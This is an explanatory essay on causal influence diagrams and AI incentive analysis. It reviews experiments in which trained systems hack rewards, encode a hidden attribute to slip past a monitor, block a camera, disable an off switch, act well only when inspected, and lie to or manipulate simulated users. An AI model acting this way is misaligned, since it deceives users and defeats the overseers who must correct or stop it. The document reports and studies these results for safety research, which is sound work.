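An analyst can instead draw each round separately, with an ordinary arrow from the first answer to the second round's label. If training scores each round on its own, no path leads from the first answer through that label to that answer's score. If developers choose a training method for its accuracy over many rounds, the later scores become part of the utility, and the diagram then admits an instrumental control incentive on the companies.

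### Merging and splitting nodes

The test's result can also depend on how much detail the diagram includes. Suppose an oracle forecasts tomorrow's rain. Its answer affects how many people carry umbrellas, but its score depends only on the rain. If one node called "world state" covers both, a path runs from the answer through that node to the score, and the test indicates an incentive that the oracle doesn't have. Using separate nodes for umbrellas and rain removes the path.

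Merging chance nodes can create such a path but can't remove one, as long as the merged graph has no loops and the analyst keeps all the arrows between the remaining nodes. Leaving out a node in the middle of a path doesn't break the path either if a direct arrow replaces the node. For example, an analyst could replace the investors with an arrow from the forecast straight to the company's fate. The diagram would still show the incentive on the company, but not the one on the investors.

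Common causes are harder to leave out. In reward modelling, a person's preferences shape all the feedback they give. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* points out that the diagram needs a node for these preferences, because they explain why pieces of feedback are correlated even when none of them causes another.

Kenton and colleagues also advise analysts to include only variables that they know how to measure and change. A user's political opinions don't easily meet this condition, since a questionnaire can measure them but there is no standard way to set them. The variables should also be logically independent. "The company fails within a week" and "the company fails within a month" shouldn't be separate nodes, because the first statement implies the second by definition.

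Confusing a policy with a decision causes a different problem. An earlier diagram of an agent whose actions people can override showed the agent's policy as an ordinary node, with an arrow from the override to the policy. This could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the state of the world, and a separate arrow between mechanisms shows that its policy can adapt to how people usually intervene.

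### Where the system ends

Analysts also have to decide what belongs to the system. Suppose an investment fund buys a forecasting model trained on old records and connects it to trading software that learns from its profits. The fund's trades are large enough to move share prices.

| System under study | Decision | Utility | Admits an instrumental control incentive on the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
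| Forecasting model and its training | Forecast | Match with old records | No |
| Model with the trading software | Trade | Profit | Yes |
| Whole fund, including its managers | Choice of model | Profit | Yes |

All three rows can be correct at once. The developers can truthfully say their model has no incentive to move prices, even though the product that contains it has one. Likewise, an oracle together with a person who carries out all its advice can have incentives that the oracle alone lacks.

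If the trading software followed a fixed rule instead of learning, it would fail the test for agents, as a thermostat does. The managers who could rewrite the rule would then be the part of the system that adapts.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* makes a similar choice for methods in which earlier AI systems help people train newer ones. It treats the earlier systems as an implementation detail because drawing them as agents made the diagram complicated without adding much insight. This simplification is reasonable if the earlier systems no longer change, but if they are still learning, the way they produce feedback can change in response to the new system's behaviour, which violates the condition on mechanisms.

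### Arrows that change during operation

A diagram's arrows are fixed, but a system's abilities can change while it runs. The coin in the counterfactual oracle was a simple case, because it determined which of two arrows had any effect. A genie with access to a computer could go through many such changes.

Suppose a genie can move money from a bank account only after it finds the password. The diagram must include, from the start, an arrow from the genie's later actions to the account balance. If the balance affects the genie's score, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the balance, even if the genie never finds the password.

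Everitt and colleagues suggest decision trees for such cases. A tree can include the choice to move money only on the branches where the genie has the password. But trees grow quickly. A diagram can represent ten yes-or-no events with ten nodes, while a tree that covers every combination has 1,024 endings.

Developers can also change a system after its diagram is drawn. If they start training a translation tool on users' ratings, its score will depend on what users think of the translations, and the old diagram won't show this dependence.

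Analysts may be unsure which arrows belong in the diagram. Designers usually know what the score depends on, because they chose it, but they know less about how people will react to an oracle's answers. Everitt and colleagues note that the path test is simple enough to repeat for several possible diagrams. For the company oracle, an analyst could draw one diagram in which investors react to the forecast and one in which they don't, then find out which assumption is true.

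### Systems that don't reason causally

In a causal influence diagram, a decision can affect only what lies downstream of it. Causal decision theory works the same way, in that an agent considers what each action would cause and chooses the one with the best expected result. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams effectively assume this theory and that not all agents reason this way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that causal decision theory is unsatisfactory even when the causal graph is correct.

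Evidential decision theory instead treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the world. The difference matters if two copies of the company oracle answer the same question. Suppose people read one copy's answer and give that copy no reward, while the other copy's answer stays secret and is scored for accuracy. Neither copy has information about which one it is. The table shows the expected score of the copy whose answer stays secret.

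| Secret answer | If the published answer is "survive" | If both copies give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Survive" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Fail" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A copy that reasons causally treats the other copy's answer as independent of its own choice. If it expects the other to answer "survive", it also answers "survive". A copy that reasons evidentially expects the other to choose as it does, so it uses the last column and answers "fail". Both copies then answer "fail", and the published forecast makes the company likely to fail.

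The secret answer never affects the company, so the path test finds no incentive. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that graphs with mechanism nodes can distinguish the main decision theories. Such graphs could represent the connection between the copies' policies, but the path test for instrumental control incentives doesn't use that connection.

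A policy can also have effects that no single decision has. Suppose an overseer decides how closely to inspect a genie's work based on how the genie usually behaves. Careless work on one job doesn't change the inspection of that job, but a policy of careless work leads to stricter inspections. Kenton and colleagues exclude agents that consider this kind of influence when planning, and leave open which agents would learn to do so.

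The arrows between mechanisms also depend on the assumption that systems choose optimally. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that these arrows reflect assumptions about how agents choose their policies. A weak oracle might never learn that its forecasts move markets, so its policy wouldn't adapt to that effect as an optimal policy would. Similarly, if the company oracle wrongly believed that nobody read its forecasts, it would answer "survive", because only 30% of companies fail without a forecast.

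### Can newer models remove these limits?

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend causal models to decisions that recur over time. Their model describes one period and specifies which variables carry over into the next. For a retrained oracle, the training records could be one of those variables. The oracle's answer affects a company, what happens to the company is added to the records, and the next period begins with those records. The diagram then shows this influence with ordinary arrows instead of an arrow between mechanisms.

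The model also includes a discount factor, which sets how much later periods count. Recall the oracle that expected to score 0.9 this week and 0.36 next week by first answering "fail", or 0.8 and 0.78 by first answering "survive". If next week's score has weight β, "survive" is better when

0.8 + 0.78β > 0.9 + 0.36β

This is true when β, the weight the oracle gives next week's score, is above about 0.24. Below that, the oracle still answers "fail", even though it has some interest in the next question.

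Benthall and Lujan also make memory explicit. In one example, a consumer can't tell whether a rise in income is temporary or permanent, and can carry only one bit of information from one period to the next. In another, the consumer can pay for a more accurate memory. An analyst could use the same approach to compare an oracle that keeps notes with one whose operators erase its memory after every question. The approach relaxes the assumption that a system remembers everything useful, but the standard solution still assumes that the system chooses the best policy within its limits.

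The model can partly represent changing abilities, because the available choices can depend on earlier events. For example, the model could let the genie move money only once the genie has the password. But the graph would still contain the arrow to the bank account, so the path test would give the same result.

Analysts can also build models of separate components and join them at shared variables. However, the 2026 theory covers only one agent and adds all the utilities together. If an analyst joined models of the fund's forecaster and its trading software, the combined model would treat accuracy and profit as goals of the same agent. The forecaster would then appear to gain by moving share prices, although its training rewards only matching old records. Benthall and Lujan leave systems with several agents to future work and don't propose a new test for incentives.

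## Do trained systems behave as their diagrams predict?

A causal influence diagram shows what a training process rewards. The system that people use is often a fixed policy that no longer receives any reward. Training selected that policy because it scored well, but it may have learned a goal other than maximizing its score, or just a habit, that happened to earn the same reward.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* predicts that such a policy will keep acting as though it were maximising its training reward. This assumes that the system "knows" what kind of problem it faces, either because engineers designed its learning algorithm for that kind of problem or because earlier training prepared the system for it. Engineers designed Q-learning, for example, for problems where a system sees the state of the world, acts and collects a reward. Later experiments applied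 Q-learning to problems that differ from the kind it was designed for.

### Predictors that agree in training

The same reasoning implies that a predictor trained on fixed labels will keep answering as though its answers had no effect. Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training doesn't determine whether it will. If an oracle learns from historical records that its answers couldn't have influenced, those records don't determine how it will behave when its answers can change the outcome.

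Suppose the newspaper's bank-run predictor learns only from times when the paper prints no forecast, and runs happen 30% of those times. The paper then starts printing its forecasts, and depositors react to them as in the earlier example.

| What the predictor learned to report | Report in training | Report once the paper prints it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast | 30% | 30% |
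| A forecast that is still accurate after people read it | 30% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Whichever forecast has the highest expected score | 30% | 100% |

All three predictors have the same training error and the same supervised learning diagram. The diagram correctly predicts how the first one will behave in use, but not the other two.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answers when choosing them. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

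Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect a trained predictor to report honestly rather than maximise its score. Both policies require it to estimate probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation to decide what to report. That calculation never helps in training, where honest reports already score best, so training may favour the simpler, honest policy. An honest predictor could still have to choose between several forecasts that would each come true, and they say that researchers understand this choice poorly.

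The records also don't show how far ahead the oracle looks. An oracle that maximises its lifetime total of correct answers would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total errors would gain from getting no more questions. But on a fixed list of training questions, both answer exactly like an oracle that considers only the current question. An oracle that had learned to be right in hindsight would try to make its forecasts come true, but this difference would appear only if it could act after giving them.

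A reader objected that oracles would obviously consider only the current question by default. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody can yet guarantee it.

Rubi and Johannes's argument is conceptual and doesn't include an experiment. A direct test would be to train a language model on forecasts that nobody read, tell it that people will read the next one, and compare its report with the table above.

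### Incentives that a learner may not notice

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a simpler case, in which a learner's outputs affect its later data during training. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A path in a diagram shows at most that an incentive could be present.

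In the first test, a predictor estimates two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the best estimate of each is 0. But if the predictor's estimate of the second number is above 0.5, the first number at the next step will be exactly 0.

Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. Estimating 0 for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always estimating just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to 1.25 but cuts the error on the first to 0. The predictor therefore does better over many steps by making its future easier to predict, even though its current estimate is worse.

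Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor to reduce its current error, almost never led to this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A copy that has made its own data easier to predict is more likely to be kept. With large populations, the predictors often used the trick, although their error was calculated the same way as before.

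The second test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that counts only its current reward should therefore always defect, and a simple learner of this kind did so almost every time. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer algorithm, cooperation appeared only if that algorithm counted rewards over more than one round.

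These results confirm the path test's predictions, provided the diagram covers the whole training process. In a diagram of one round, no path leads from the learner's move through the next round to the learner's score. Adding an outer algorithm that counts later rewards creates such a path.

Two other results don't fit this explanation. Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when it replaced learners after every round, and so had no longer a time horizon than they did. Q-learning, with no outer algorithm and no weight on future rewards, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

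Krueger and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to a correlation between consecutive moves. The learner usually repeats its previous move, so it mostly compares a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation with −0.5 for defecting after defection. If each move had followed each previous move equally often, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5. The result contradicts the diagram's prediction about behaviour but doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes an optimal policy. A designer who relied on the missing path would still have been wrong about three of the five learners.

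Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the future easier, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so there is no longer a path from the first learner's action to its own later score. In both tests the unwanted behaviour fell almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

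The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. The simulated users become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts first, and those who like what they see come back more often. Across 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

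### When a person overrides the system

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares learning algorithms on the same task with the same rewards. The system chooses whether to do the task in simulation or for real, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other version. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function for one point more in either case.

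Each time the system starts the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system gets a reward of −3. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

| Algorithm | Version chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
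|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

A system that chose the real task and always worked honestly would average 1.8.

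The algorithms differ in what they learn from an override. Q-learning values each action as if the system could freely take the best action at every later step. When the supervisor aborts the task, Q-learning learns that aborting earns −3, but it doesn't lower its estimate for exploiting the flaw. Virtual Sarsa doesn't lower that estimate either, because it values each action as if the system's own policy will choose the next one.

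Empirical Sarsa uses the action that happens next, including any override. It learns to avoid the real task because starting it ends badly, but it doesn't learn to behave better during the task. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by total reward. They found the policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw during the real task.

From a diagram of the environment alone, an analyst would expect every system to adapt to the supervisor, since the supervisor affects its reward. That is true of evolution strategies but not of Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt instead draw the problem that each algorithm solves in the long run, which may differ from the real one. The diagram for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leaves out the override. The diagram for empirical Sarsa includes overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and the diagram for evolution strategies includes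 both current and later overrides. All four algorithms behaved as these diagrams predict.

The difference also matters for genies and sovereigns, because it can determine whether they resist being stopped. In a gridworld with an off switch, a supervisor could prevent the system from moving unless the system disabled the switch first. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone. Virtual Sarsa disabled it more often late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable learning.

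Ignoring overrides can hurt performance. In another gridworld, the system could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two algorithms avoided it. Engineers could correct this by recording the move the system chose instead of the move it made, so that Q-learning would learn that its choices work badly after drinking. This works only if the change to an action depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there, so it would fail with a supervisor who checks the policy's behaviour in other states.

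The two versions of Sarsa respond differently to overrides, although both learn about the policy they are using. This rules out an earlier study's suggestion that the important distinction is between algorithms that learn about the policy in use and algorithms that can learn about a different one.

Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four here, even though they earn the least reward. The repeated attempts by these two algorithms to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward function is wrong, whereas the behavior of the system trained with evolution strategies hides the error. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to systems that store a separate value for each action in each state, so they don't directly cover language models.

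### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* also used trained systems to test whether crediting each action only with its immediate reward and approval removes the incentive to influence later states. In its two experiments with language models, the two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

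With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained one step at a time submitted a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. The researchers trained each version ten times.

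In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

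The model trained one step at a time scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor that checked its summaries almost never found a reference to nationality. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For two otherwise identical applicants, it described the Welsh woman as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and the English woman as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the original correct decisions, this model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained one step at a time barely changed.

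A third experiment used a gridworld in which a system earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box unless the system blocks its view with another box. Systems that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but those trained one step at a time didn't. To check whether one-step training had merely failed to discover this strategy, the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera. One-step training removed the behavior, which supports the explanation based on incentives.

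All three experiments confirm the path test's prediction, and so does a modified version of the loan experiment. In that version, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval score. This added a path from the summary through the decision to the approval score. The model again learned to encode nationality, even though training still covered only one step at a time.

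Training may not produce the behaviour that the reward favours. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality openly would have earned a higher reward than hiding it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so training rarely had a chance to reward mentioning it.

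In one experiment, two systems bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. Training across the whole series gave them an incentive to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems tried several ways to coordinate, including opening bids that encoded their limits, and earned more when they coordinated. But they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did with one-step training. The researchers call the result inconclusive and attribute it to the training setup. It at least shows that a system can have an incentive and still not learn to act on it consistently.

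One-step training doesn't rule out longer tricks either. If the first step of such a trick also earns a high immediate reward, the system can set up the trick by accident and exploit it later. *MONA* considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks.

### Language models that learn from users' approval

An oracle with a human judge can earn approval by agreeing with the judge or by changing the judge's mind. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports both behaviours in language models trained on simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

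In two of the four kinds of conversation, the model could get high ratings just by agreeing with the user. In one, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. In the other, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to agree even with extreme political views. This fits the prediction that a judge's predictable mistakes reward dishonest answers. It doesn't test for an instrumental control incentive on users' beliefs, because the model could get approval without changing them.

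In the third kind, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking software returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give low ratings if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the fourth, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

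These last two results agree with the path test, because the model's replies raised its reward by changing what users believed or did, but they don't isolate the effect of that path. A stricter experiment would train another model on users whose choices didn't depend on its advice, then check whether it still left out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated good experiences are unrealistic.

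The training also produced targeted manipulation. In one version of the conversations about harmful desires, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, and these users were described in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. An optimal policy would do the same, since it can use anything the system observes about a user. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the change when so few users were vulnerable.

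Neither remedy that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. Adding safety examples improved the model's benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the other remedy, a second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to influence users' ratings another way, by talking users out of booking.

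Training over as many as ten steps didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, though longer conversations might give a model more ways to influence its users. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show whether a longer horizon strengthens the incentive. Harmful behaviour also increased when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

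None of the users in the study by Williams and colleagues were real people, but the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which human evaluators rated answers to factual and coding questions. Training on human feedback could lead models to convince those evaluators that wrong answers were right. Neither study asked a model to forecast events that its own answer could bring about, so neither tests whether language models learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.
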